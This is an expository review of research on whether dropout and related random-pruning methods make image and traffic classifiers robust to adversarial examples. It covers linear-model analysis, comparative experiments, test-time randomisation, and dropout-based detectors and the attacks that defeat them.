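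People often describe dropout as a computationally efficient way to average many thinned networks, so the result for twelve networks is relevant to it. The twelve differed in their initial weights, dropout masks and order of training images. If their mistakes had been specific to each network, averaging should have cancelled them, but it did not. Even examples built against a single member fooled the whole group 87.9% of the time.

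These experiments show that dropout is not enough to make a network robust, but they don't measure how much it helps, because Goodfellow and colleagues give no FGSM result for the same network without dropout. A one-step attack is sufficient for the negative finding, since any attack that succeeds has found real adversarial examples. The adversarially trained model's 17.9% error rate is less reliable as evidence of robustness, because a stronger attack could raise it. Goodfellow noted in 2018 that attacks using more computation could break this model, and later experiments explain why.

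In the same 2018 lecture, he called dropout a good regulariser that "does not seem to offer any adversarial robustness". He pointed out that many of the networks in the early papers had been trained with it. He was judging existing results, not reporting a new experiment.

In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) argue that researchers gave up on regularisation too soon, after trying only modest amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Adversarial examples transfer between networks, which had seemed to rule out overfitting as the cause because people thought of overfitting as random. Galloway and colleagues reply that oversized networks can all overfit in the same way if they learn from the same images by the same procedure.

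Their strongest result comes from a small three-layer network with heavy weight decay on CIFAR-10. It kept about 40% accuracy under 50-step PGD at ε = 8/255, within six points of the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues. However, they had also trained it adversarially, and its clean accuracy was only 56%. They did not test dropout. Goodfellow agrees that enough weight decay makes a network robust, but says that it greatly reduces clean accuracy. Weight decay directly shrinks the weights that an attacker exploits. It is easiest to see in a linear model whether dropout does anything similar.

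### What dropout penalises in a linear model

Suppose a model predicts a number ŷ = Σ wⱼxⱼ, and training minimises the squared error (y − ŷ)². Dropout on the inputs at rate p replaces each xⱼ with its masked and rescaled version x̃ⱼ, which has mean xⱼ and variance xⱼ² · p/(1 − p). Because the masks are independent, the variances of the terms wⱼx̃ⱼ add up, and the expected loss is

𝔼[(y − Σ wⱼx̃ⱼ)²] = (y − Σ wⱼxⱼ)² + (p / (1 − p)) · Σ wⱼ²xⱼ²

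The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty on the squared contributions wⱼxⱼ, and it is all that dropout adds in this model.

An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can shift the prediction by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ2 attacker can shift it by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the length of the weight vector. The table compares these shifts with the dropout penalty at p = 0.5, for weight vectors that all correctly predict 1. The first two rows use 3,072 inputs, the number in a CIFAR-10 image.

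| Inputs | Weights | Dropout penalty | ℓ∞ shift | ℓ2 shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072, all equal to 1 | 1 on one input, 0 elsewhere | 1 | ε | ε |
| 3,072, all equal to 1 | 1/3,072 on each | 0.0003 | ε | 0.018ε |
| 1 and 1 | 5 and −4 | 41 | 9ε | 6.4ε |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | ε | 0.71ε |
| 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | ε | ε |
| 1 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 5 | 0.5 | 5.5ε | 5.0ε |

Spreading the weight evenly over 3,072 equal inputs cuts the dropout penalty by a factor of 3,072, so training with dropout strongly favours it. As in the earlier calculation, spreading the weight weakens the ℓ2 attacker but not the ℓ∞ attacker.

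The ℓ∞ exposure stays the same in that case only because every weight is positive. With weights of 5 and −4, the two inputs largely cancel in ordinary use, but an attacker can raise one and lower the other so that their effects add. Dropout penalises these weights heavily because removing either input ruins the prediction, and here it reduces exposure under both norms.

Dropout can also make a network easier to fool. In the last pair, one input is ten times fainter than the other. Ignoring the faint input would be safest, but dropout's penalty is lowest when both inputs contribute equally, which requires a weight of 5 on the faint one. Compared with ignoring the faint input, this halves the penalty but increases the attacker's shift more than fivefold, because dropout removes a fraction of an input's contribution while the attacker adds a fixed amount to its raw value. A real data set would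 average these effects over many images, and the outcome would depend on how strong and how redundant its features are.

For logistic regression, a two-class linear classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues show that adversarial training on worst-case ℓ∞ examples amounts to subtracting the attacker's advantage, ε‖w‖₁, from the margin by which the model classifies each image correctly. An ordinary penalty on ‖w‖₁ looks similar but is harder to use in a deep network. When they applied one to the first layer of a maxout network, a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% error on its training images, and smaller coefficients gave no regularisation benefit.

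Tanay and Griffin, cited by Galloway and colleagues, argue that linearity alone cannot explain adversarial examples, because a unit's ordinary output grows with the number of inputs, just as the attacker's shift does. Their objection to the linear account doesn't affect the table, where the prediction is 1 in every row.

### What changes in hidden layers

Most networks apply dropout to hidden units instead of pixels. In the last layer, the formula still holds for squared loss if the hidden outputs hⱼ replace the inputs xⱼ. With cross-entropy, or with dropout in earlier layers, it is at best an approximation. Dropout should still favor sharing a decision among several units, which is the effect that the usual argument for dropout relies on.

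Spreading weight across hidden units doesn't necessarily protect against an attacker, because the attacker changes pixels, and one pixel can affect many hidden units at once. Suppose a hundred hidden units all compute the same weighted sum of pixels, v·x. Dividing the output weight equally among them, instead of putting it all on one, cuts the dropout penalty to a hundredth. But the network still computes v·x, so an attacker can shift its output exactly as far as before, under either norm. Spreading helps against an ℓ2 attacker only if the units depend on different pixels, and dropout doesn't enforce that.

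The penalty also depends on the size of each hidden output, not on how quickly that output changes with the pixels. A network can therefore keep the dropout penalty low in its later layers while its early layers amplify tiny changes in the image. Theory gives no good reason to expect protection under ℓ∞ budgets and only a conditional one under ℓ2, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

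### Comparisons with and without dropout

*Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) comes closest to the fair test described earlier, in which only dropout varies. Vivek and Babu trained a small convolutional network on clean MNIST digits with a range of dropout rates and attacked it with 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3. They applied dropout either after the fully connected layer only, as is usual, or after every non-linear layer, including the convolutional ones. Neither placement made the network significantly more robust at any rate they tried.

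This is good evidence against a large effect from dropout, but the attack budget is too large to reveal a small one. Without any defence, the network's accuracy under this attack was 0.01%. If dropout had made each digit slightly harder to attack, the network would still have misclassified nearly all of them.

*Defective Convolutional Networks* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2019) used CIFAR-10 to test two forms of dropout meant to work better in convolutional layers than ordinary dropout does. SpatialDropout removes whole channels, each of which records where one pattern occurs in the image. DropBlock removes a square of units within a channel, 3×3 in this study, so that neighbouring units cannot supply the missing information.

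Luo and colleagues built adversarial examples on a separate copy of the network at ε = 8/255 and transferred them to networks with and without dropout. On transferred PGD examples, accuracy fell from 16.0% for the standard network to 14.3% with SpatialDropout and 12.7% with DropBlock. Both methods slightly raised clean accuracy, from 95.4% to about 96%, so dropout was improving generalization as intended.

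Luo and colleagues also ran the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted labels and so works even when gradients are useless. It starts from a noisy image that the network already misclassifies and moves it gradually towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The median final perturbation, converted to an ℓ2 distance with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, was about 0.15 for a standard ResNet, 0.15 with SpatialDropout and 0.14 with DropBlock. Dropout therefore did not help here either, although they used only a little, removing 10% of the activations in a late block of layers.

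In *ROBY*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), dropout even seems to make networks easier to fool. The paper is mainly about estimating robustness without attacking a network, by measuring how tightly the network groups images of the same class. To check this measure, they trained four small convolutional networks on each of three data sets, with and without dropout and with and without pooling, a step that shrinks the feature maps. The table gives the success rate of an ℓ∞ PGD attack, so lower is better. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

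| Data set | Pooling | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 94.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| MNIST | Yes | 92.5% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | No | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 99.3% | 98.1% |

In five of the six pairs, the attack did better against the network with dropout. The difference was 14 points for the MNIST pair with pooling, but at most three points for the others and less than half a point for two of them. Chen and colleagues report only one run per network, so even the 14-point difference could be partly due to the random seed. The CIFAR-10 networks were also poor classifiers, with clean accuracy between 56% and 62%, and the attack on them, as described, used a step size twice its budget.

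Chen and colleagues suggest that the networks without dropout are more robust because they have more neurons and a more complicated structure. That explanation doesn't fit ordinary dropout, which disables units only during training. Dropout may reduce a network's effective capacity during training, but their experiment does not test that. The safest reading is that dropout gave no consistent benefit.

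A larger study outside image classification found much the same. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of networks that classify internet traffic as benign or malicious. They varied the depth from one to five hidden layers and the number of input features from 12 to 123, and compared a dropout rate of 0.5 with none. Dropout changed the attack success rate only marginally, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The deepest network did slightly better with dropout.

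Overlapping intervals do not prove that dropout has no effect, particularly when the averages combine easy and hard attack settings. Traffic features also differ from pixels, and these networks had no convolutional layers. The study is still useful because depth, the number of features and the activation function all had visible effects on the same measure, while dropout did not.

### Dropping texture on purpose

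Ordinary dropout removes units at random, but some researchers have tried choosing which to remove based on what they respond to. Convolutional networks tend to rely on texture more than people do, and often label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Small perturbations can change fine texture much more easily than overall shape, so a network that relied more on shape might be harder to fool.

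Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, built a method on this idea, called InfoDrop. It compares each small patch with its neighbours. A patch of fur or plain sky looks like the patches around it and so carries little information, while an edge or an eye stands out. The chance of dropping the unit that reads a patch is proportional to

e^(−I/T)

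where I is the patch's estimated information and T is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature, InfoDrop drops only units that read the most repetitive patches. At a very high temperature, the differences vanish and it becomes ordinary dropout.

Shi and colleagues applied InfoDrop to the early layers during training, then removed it and trained briefly on clean images, so the finished network is deterministic. To check that the network had learned to use shape, they cut test images into a 4×4 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the outline but keeps the texture. A regular network kept 93% of its accuracy, and one trained with InfoDrop kept 80%.

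Their CIFAR-10 results under PGD are as follows.

| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.57% | 55.26% | 7.99% | 0.01% |
| Ordinary with InfoDrop | 94.08% | 59.35% | 12.41% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial | 86.62% | 82.03% | 77.44% | 42.05% |
| Adversarial with InfoDrop | 86.50% | 82.06% | 77.41% | 43.19% |

Without adversarial training, InfoDrop adds about four points at the two smallest budgets. This effect is probably real, but at the usual budget of 8/255 the network still fails on practically every image, so testing only at that budget would have missed it.

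Adding InfoDrop to adversarial training gains 1.1 points at a budget of 8/255 and nothing at the smaller budgets. The gain could be real, but a single difference this small is weak evidence, given sampling error and variation between training runs.

We also learn little from it about ordinary dropout, which Shi and colleagues did not include in this test. They did include it in a test where a network must recognise new classes of bird from one example each. Ordinary dropout raised accuracy from 35.2% to 35.5%, and InfoDrop at its best temperature raised it to 37.9%, so most of the benefit came from choosing what to drop, at least in that task.

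### Units that never come back

Luo and colleagues go further than InfoDrop by proposing defective convolutional layers, in which some units always output zero. They choose these units at random before training and keep the same ones off during training and testing. The next layer therefore always receives a feature map with many gaps. They argue that fine texture cannot be conveyed accurately through these gaps, but larger shapes can.

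The mask has a formula similar to dropout's, but it never changes, so the network always gives the same output for the same input. An attacker who knows the weights and the mask can run ordinary PGD without averaging over random draws.

With 93% of the units in its early layers switched off, the network had 91.1% clean accuracy and 88.4% accuracy on transferred PGD examples at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 87.3% and 86.0% on the same tests, but only 45.8% under a white-box attack with 20-step PGD. A transfer result can thus overstate white-box accuracy by 40 points even when the defence is genuine. Luo and colleagues built the transferred examples on a standard network, and these may simply transfer poorly to a network that relies on different features.

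The boundary attack is more informative because it targets the defended network itself. The median ℓ2 perturbation was about 0.33 for a defective network and 0.15 for the standard one. This suggests a real gain, since the attack does not depend on gradients, although a stronger attack might find smaller perturbations. The gain is modest, because an attacker with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 could still fool the defective network on at least half of the tested images.

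The effect of removing units depends heavily on which layers they are in. Luo and colleagues switched off 70% of the units in different parts of a ResNet and attacked it with PGD examples from another architecture at ε = 16/255. The network resisted 87% of the examples when the missing units were in the early layers and 12% when they were in the late layers, compared with 14% when none were missing. Removing single units also worked much better than removing whole channels. At a removal rate of 50%, the network resisted 70% of the examples with single units removed and 20% with whole channels removed.

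Luo and colleagues' dropout networks lost 10% of their activity in a late block, while the defective network in the same test lost 93% in early blocks. The networks therefore differ in how much activity is removed and where, as well as in whether the mask is permanent, which complicates the comparison. Comparing the defective network with one that had heavy dropout in its early layers would have been fairer.

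### How a network learns to defeat FGSM

Dropout has a much larger effect when the training images are adversarial, because of a defect in one-step adversarial training. This method generates its examples with FGSM because PGD is slow. Training can lower the loss on those examples either by making the network robust or by changing its gradients so that FGSM steps in a harmless direction.

Suppose the loss on an image is 0.10. Lowering one pixel by ε would raise the loss to 3, and raising it by ε would reduce the loss to 0.05. If the loss rises slightly with the pixel value at the starting point, FGSM raises the pixel and produces an image with a lower loss than the original. PGD can still find the adversarial example with the lower pixel value by starting from a random point beyond this small local slope.

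Vivek and Babu tracked this process with a simple ratio:

R = loss on the attacked images / loss on the same images before the attack

When R is above 1, the attack is making the images harder to classify. In one-step training on MNIST, R rose at first and then fell quickly, dropping below 1 after about 2,000 iterations. From then on, FGSM was making the images easier to classify, so the network was no longer training on useful adversarial examples. With PGD training, R rose and then levelled off.

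Vivek and Babu attribute the failure to overfitting. They generated a fixed set of FGSM examples from a separate, normally trained network and measured the loss on them throughout training. This loss began to rise just as R began to fall, so the network was getting worse on adversarial examples that were not generated from its own gradients. They saw the same rise in loss when they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with examples from each of four networks.

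The finished CIFAR-10 network had 94.0% accuracy on clean images, 98.5% under FGSM and 0.09% under 7-step PGD. Higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images is a clear sign of masking, because a working attack cannot make images easier to classify. The network in Pan's later experiment failed in the same way.

### Dropout as a repair for one-step training

Dropout is an obvious remedy if overfitting causes the collapse, but Vivek and Babu found that the usual arrangement, with dropout only after the fully connected layer, left networks given one-step training about as vulnerable as before. This agreed with earlier studies. Dropout after every non-linear layer, including the convolutional ones, made the networks much more robust. On MNIST, robustness peaked at a dropout rate of 0.4, and higher rates reduced accuracy on both clean and attacked images because the network could no longer fit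 the data.

The best fixed rate varies between networks and is hard to find, so they start high and reduce the rate in a straight line to zero. At training iteration t out of a total of N, the rate is

pₜ = max(0, P · (1 − t / (rN)))

where P is the starting rate and r is the fraction of training after which dropout ends. For CIFAR-10, they set both to 0.5 and trained for 100 epochs. The rate therefore starts at 0.5, falls to 0.25 after 25 epochs and reaches zero after 50. The second half of training uses FGSM examples with no dropout at all.

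Dropout is timed to counter overfitting early in training, when the network changes its weights in large steps and can quickly adapt to the one-step attack. On MNIST, ending dropout before the halfway point made the network less robust to multi-step attacks. Starting with a dropout rate above 0.8 also reduced robustness, because the network underfitted.

The table compares the methods under white-box PGD attacks, with 7 steps for CIFAR-10 and 40 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The maximum perturbation is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST. TRADES is a variant of multi-step adversarial training that also encourages the network's output to change smoothly.

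| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | Seconds per CIFAR-10 epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.75% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 104 |
| One-step adversarial | 94.04% | 0.09% | 0.17% | 16.65% | 159 |
| One-step with scheduled dropout | 82.01% | 45.66% | 88.51% | 69.51% | 187 |
| PGD adversarial | 85.70% | 47.23% | 92.08% | 75.18% | 820 |
| TRADES | 87.20% | 50.03% | 95.05% | 78.04% | 1,558 |

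On CIFAR-10, scheduled dropout raises robust accuracy from almost nothing to within 1.57 points of PGD training, in less than a quarter of the time. That gap is slightly more than the standard deviation of 1.26 points over three runs with scheduled dropout. The gap in clean accuracy is nearly four points. On the other two data sets, its robust accuracy is about four and six points lower than PGD training's.

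Vivek and Babu took reasonable care to rule out masking. PGD lowered their networks' accuracy more than FGSM did, white-box attacks lowered it more than transferred ones, and a large enough budget brought it to zero. Running PGD for many more steps lowered accuracy only slightly before it levelled off. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.71 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.10 after plain one-step training and 0.88 after PGD training. They published before AutoAttack became the standard test. A stronger attack would probably lower the 45.66% somewhat, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' network, but it is unlikely to erase a difference of 45 points.

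However, these networks learn robustness from the adversarial training examples, and dropout helps by preventing the network from overfitting to FGSM, which keeps those examples adversarial. Dropout and one-step training worked only in combination. The same placement of dropout had no significant effect on networks trained on clean digits, and one-step training without dropout also failed.

Other methods can prevent the collapse without dropout. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which produce sharp decision boundaries.

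LAP, the remedy in that 2025 work, perturbs the network's weights during training, which flattens the loss surface in individual layers and in the network as a whole. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, twice the usual budget, one-step training with LAP reached 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. An earlier form of weight perturbation had 0% accuracy under the same attack, despite 88.5% clean accuracy. These figures are not directly comparable with Vivek and Babu's, because the budget was larger and the attack stronger, but they support the view that the collapse comes from a shortcut that training can block in more than one way.

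Multi-step adversarial training has a slower problem of its own called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images peaks and then declines as training continues. Vivek and Babu's experiments don't show whether scheduled dropout fixes this, because they added dropout only to one-step training and saw no overfitting when they trained with PGD on MNIST.

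## Does leaving dropout on at test time protect a network?

The argument for leaving dropout on at test time is that each query runs through a different sub-network, so a gradient computed on one sub-network may point in the wrong direction for attacking the next.

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, present the idea as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. The best strategy in such games is generally random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always picks rock soon loses.

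The analogy holds only if the sub-networks have different weaknesses. If one perturbation fools nearly all of them, the attacker doesn't need to know which sub-network will run next, and the randomness only makes that perturbation harder to find.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon and colleagues' method, stochastic activation pruning, is a weighted form of dropout that works on networks that have already finished training. In a layer with outputs h₁, h₂ and so on, it draws r units with replacement, picking unit j each time with probability

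pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

It sets the units it never drew to zero and rescales the others:

h̃ⱼ = hⱼ / (1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ)

The denominator is the probability of picking unit j at least once in r draws, so each unit's average output stays the same. In a layer of four units with outputs 4, 3, 2 and 1, four draws keep the strongest unit 87% of the time and the weakest 34% of the time. When kept, the strongest unit's output rises to 4.60 and the weakest's to 2.91. Favouring strong outputs does less damage than ordinary dropout to a network that never trained with missing units.

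They pruned every layer of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, making as many draws in each layer as it had units. The table gives accuracy under an iterative version of FGSM, with ε on the 8-bit scale.

| Network under attack | Source of the attacker's gradients | Clean | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | Unpruned network | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| Pruned | Pruned network, average of 10 draws | 83.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
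| Pruned | Unpruned network | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

Pruning appears to raise accuracy under attack by as much as 46 points while lowering clean accuracy by 6.5 points. However, the attack that ignored the pruning did better than the one that took it into account, which is a sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to noise in the pruned network's gradients. The attack was also very short. It moved each pixel by 1 per step and took only as many steps as the budget allowed, which was four at ε = 4.

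Ordinary dropout did not help in the same study, whether the researchers added it after training, used it in both training and testing, or used it only in training. They suspect that training with dropout makes all the masked networks behave alike, which would remove the variety that the game-theoretic argument needs. Random noise on the weights or activations did not help either, and the researchers could not explain why only pruning seemed to work.

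### Defensive dropout

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, got much better results from ordinary dropout. They treat the training and test dropout rates as separate settings. The defender first picks the training rate, usually between 0.3 and 0.7, that gives the best clean accuracy, and fixes the weights. The defender then raises the test rate step by step from zero until clean accuracy has dropped by the maximum tolerable amount, because higher test rates lowered the attack success rate.

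The networks had four convolutional and two fully connected layers, with dropout only on the first fully connected layer. Each attack was designed to make the network predict a chosen wrong label. The saliency map attack in the table changes only the few pixels that most influence that label.

| Attack success rate | No dropout | Training dropout only | Training and test dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
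| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 32.48% | 15.87% | 13.89% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 40.67% | 22.74% | 16.44% |
| MNIST, saliency map | 91.89% | 90.67% | 26.78% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100% | 13.89% |

On CIFAR-10, with both dropout rates set to 0.7, the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 100% to 43.33%. Accuracy on clean images was 77%, compared with about 80% for the best network.

Training-time dropout accounts for most of the improvement against FGSM on CIFAR-10, but it barely helps against the two stronger attacks on MNIST, so its effect on FGSM is unlikely to reflect real robustness. FGSM was also a poor test here. It could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, yet it produced the chosen label on only a third of images against an undefended network.

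The Carlini-Wagner result is more impressive, but the attack was handicapped. It ran 100 gradient steps for each of ten values of its constant c, and it took its gradients from sampled sub-networks, as training with dropout does, instead of averaging over many masks at each step. It also minimizes the perturbation, so unless the attacker sets a margin, its examples end up barely across the decision boundary, where a new mask can easily change the classification back.

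The MNIST results fit this explanation. A test-time dropout rate of 0.1, which removes about 20 of the layer's 200 units, cut Carlini-Wagner success from 100% to 24.66%. Raising the rate to 0.3 lowered success only to 24.00%. If each missing unit had added real protection, we would expect a more gradual decline.

### How much noise can an attacker average away?

Wang and colleagues attribute the protection to the variance of the gradients. They sampled 50 gradients for each of five input values of a CIFAR-10 image and found that the spread grew with the test dropout rate. But this variance gives weak protection, because an attacker can reduce it by taking more samples.

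Suppose that, over all masks, the gradient for one pixel value has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the noise is five times as large as the signal. Averaging n gradients divides the standard deviation by √n. If the gradients are roughly normally distributed, the results are as follows.

| Gradients averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the right sign | Share of the full effect |
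|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 74% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 98% | 95% |

The last column assumes a linear model in which the mean gradient has the same size, and the noise is the same, for every pixel value. It gives the attacker's expected effect on the loss as a percentage of the effect achieved by an attacker who knows the exact average gradient. If 58% of the signs are right and 42% are wrong, the result is 58% − 42% = 16%.

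Even 16% is far more than guessing would achieve, because random signs on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically produce about 1.8% of the full effect, in either direction.

The attacker has to average many more gradients when the noise is much larger. If the standard deviation were 5 instead of 0.5, getting the sign right 98% of the time would take 10,000 gradients per step, and ten would get it right only slightly more than half the time. Stochastic activation pruning may be such a case.

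### Activation pruning and a corrected attack

Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per attack step and reported reducing the accuracy of activation pruning on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. This became the standard account of how the defence failed.

*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) corrects that account. The attack had been tested on a flawed re-implementation of the defence that was weaker than the original. The ten-sample attack was not effective against a correct version.

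The defence still failed, but to a different attack, which took its gradients from the undefended network and reduced accuracy to 0.1% at ε = 0.031. This is in effect BPDA with the unpruned network as the differentiable stand-in. Pruning leaves each unit's average output unchanged, so the unpruned network behaves much like the average of the pruned ones, and its gradient contains no noise.

Dhillon and colleagues' own results had already suggested this. At ε = 4, an attack using gradients from the unpruned network reduced accuracy to 50.8%, while one that averaged ten noisy gradients reduced it only to 76.7%. The rescaling probably adds to the noise. With 100 draws, a unit that contributes 0.1% of a layer's total output is kept less than 10% of the time, but when it is kept, the method multiplies its output by more than ten.

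Athalye and colleagues were right that the defence relied on masked gradients, but averaging gradients over ten samples was not enough to defeat it. When an averaging attack fails against a randomised defence, an evaluator should also try computing the gradients with the randomness switched off.

### The same tests on defensive dropout

Wang and Wang, who led the defensive dropout paper, ran both tests on it a year later with colleagues in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019). They attacked the same CIFAR-10 architecture with 100 steps of PGD, using single noisy gradients, averages of ten, and gradients computed with dropout switched off. At ε = 8/255, PGD produced the target label on every image despite the dropout.

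Averaging improved the attack only slightly, because single gradients already worked well. Switching dropout off had a similar effect with a tenth of the computation. This suggests that the 43.33% from 2018 was due to the particular attack used. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises an ℓ2 distance, while PGD had a fixed ℓ∞ budget.

They also measured how often PGD failed on average over a range of budgets.

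| Network | Spread of gradients | Clean accuracy | PGD failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 79.17% | 29.18% |
| Activation pruning, one layer | 0.03 | 79.16% | 29.40% |
| Dropout at 0.1 | 0.11 | 79.08% | 29.60% |
| Dropout at 0.3 | 0.23 | 78.65% | 29.63% |
| Dropout at 0.7 | 0.52 | 76.02% | 32.62% |

A dropout rate of 0.7 stopped 3.4 percentage points more of the attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points. Across the range of dropout rates tested, protection against PGD rose by about 0.8 points for each point of clean accuracy lost, compared with about 7.4 points for adversarial training. Activation pruning looks especially weak here, but it was applied to only one layer, so this result is weak evidence about the original method.

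Wang and colleagues argue that dropout fails because all the sub-networks derive from one central network, which the attacker can use in their place. Their alternative, hierarchical random switching, has no central network. It divides the network into two blocks, trains up to 30 versions of each with different weights, and picks one version of each block at random for every prediction. With 30 versions per block, there are 900 possible networks. In that setup, PGD succeeded 51.1% of the time at 8/255, and clean accuracy fell by at most half a point.

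This agrees with the game-theoretic argument, since separately trained networks are more likely to have different weaknesses. But the attack averaged only ten gradients, and its stated step size was about three times the budget, so a more careful attack might do much better. The protection also depends on having many versions. With five versions per block, an attack with a better loss function succeeded 81.2% of the time.

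### Dropout as a detector

Researchers have also used the disagreement between sub-networks as a warning. In Monte Carlo dropout, the defender runs the same image many times with different masks and measures how much the answers vary. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used 50 runs and computed

U(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖yₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σₜ yₜ‖²

where T is the number of runs and yₜ is the list of class probabilities from run t. If every run gives the same answer, U is zero. If half the runs are certain of "cat" and the other half of "dog", the first term is 1, the second is 0.5, and U is 0.5. The detector flags an image when U exceeds a threshold.

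The justification for leaving dropout on at test time is Bayesian. A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over many possible sets of weights instead of a single set, and the predictions from these sets disagree where the training data don't determine the answer. Gal and Ghahramani showed that a network trained with dropout approximates such a model. Feinman and colleagues expected adversarial images to lie away from the training data, where disagreement should be high. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) found this pattern on MNIST, where uncertainty kept rising as the perturbation grew.

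The table gives the share of adversarial images on which the network was more uncertain than on the original image.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Iterative FGSM, stopping at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Iterative FGSM, continuing well past the boundary | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

Near the decision boundary, small changes to the network change the label, so the runs disagree. An attack that keeps going reaches a region where nearly every sub-network gives the same wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose for only 4% of images attacked this way, so an attacker could evade this test without knowing it exists. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) also describes cases where dropout fails to capture the full Bayesian uncertainty.

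Feinman and colleagues added a density test to catch these confident mistakes. It compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class. The test scored 98.8% of the confident CIFAR-10 examples lower than their original images. Together, the two tests ranked a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary or noisy one about 86% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 93% on MNIST.

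Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested both parts. The density test failed on CIFAR-10 even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, because 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite using a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that changes as few pixels as possible.

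The dropout test did better. Using 30 runs per image, it caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack was made without knowledge of the test. The first adaptive attack treated "detected" as an extra class to avoid, but the test still caught 60% of its examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to its objective, which combined logits with an uncertainty score based on softmax probabilities. They found no constant that balanced the two well enough for gradient descent to work.

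An attacker can avoid the problem by looking for an image that nearly every sub-network misclassifies in the same way, so that the runs agree and uncertainty is low. Carlini and Wagner's final attack succeeded 98% of the time. Anyone who had stopped testing after the first adaptive attack would have overestimated the detector's robustness.

Alshemali, Graham and Kalita (2019), in *Toward Robust Image Classification*, combined dropout uncertainty with pre-processing. Their system rejects an image if uncertainty is high and accepts it if uncertainty is low. If uncertainty is in between, the system cuts five overlapping crops from the image, enlarges each to full size and classifies them. It accepts the image if at least four crops receive the original label.

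On MNIST, with half the images clean and half adversarial, the system correctly classified 96.1% of images as clean or adversarial for FGSM, 96.4% for iterative FGSM and 98.3% for the saliency map attack. In the FGSM test, it missed 5% of the adversarial images and rejected just under 3% of the clean ones.

None of the three attacks tested used knowledge of the defense, and the Carlini-Wagner attack was not among them. An attacker can also bypass the crops with an image that nearly every sub-network misclassifies in the same way. Such an image has low uncertainty, so the system accepts it without checking the crops.

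### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

An attacker may want to change a model's uncertainty without caring about the label. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed attacks that can push a Bayesian model's predictions towards any target, including complete uncertainty or complete confidence. If μ(x′) is the model's average prediction for the altered image x′ and G is the attacker's target, the attack minimises

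J(x′) = ‖μ(x′) − G‖²

The gradient of J is the product of the remaining error, 2(μ(x′) − G), and the slope of μ. Both are averages over the model's random weights, so the attacker has to estimate them by sampling. The attack draws a separate set of samples for each, because the product of two noisy estimates is correct on average only if their errors are independent.

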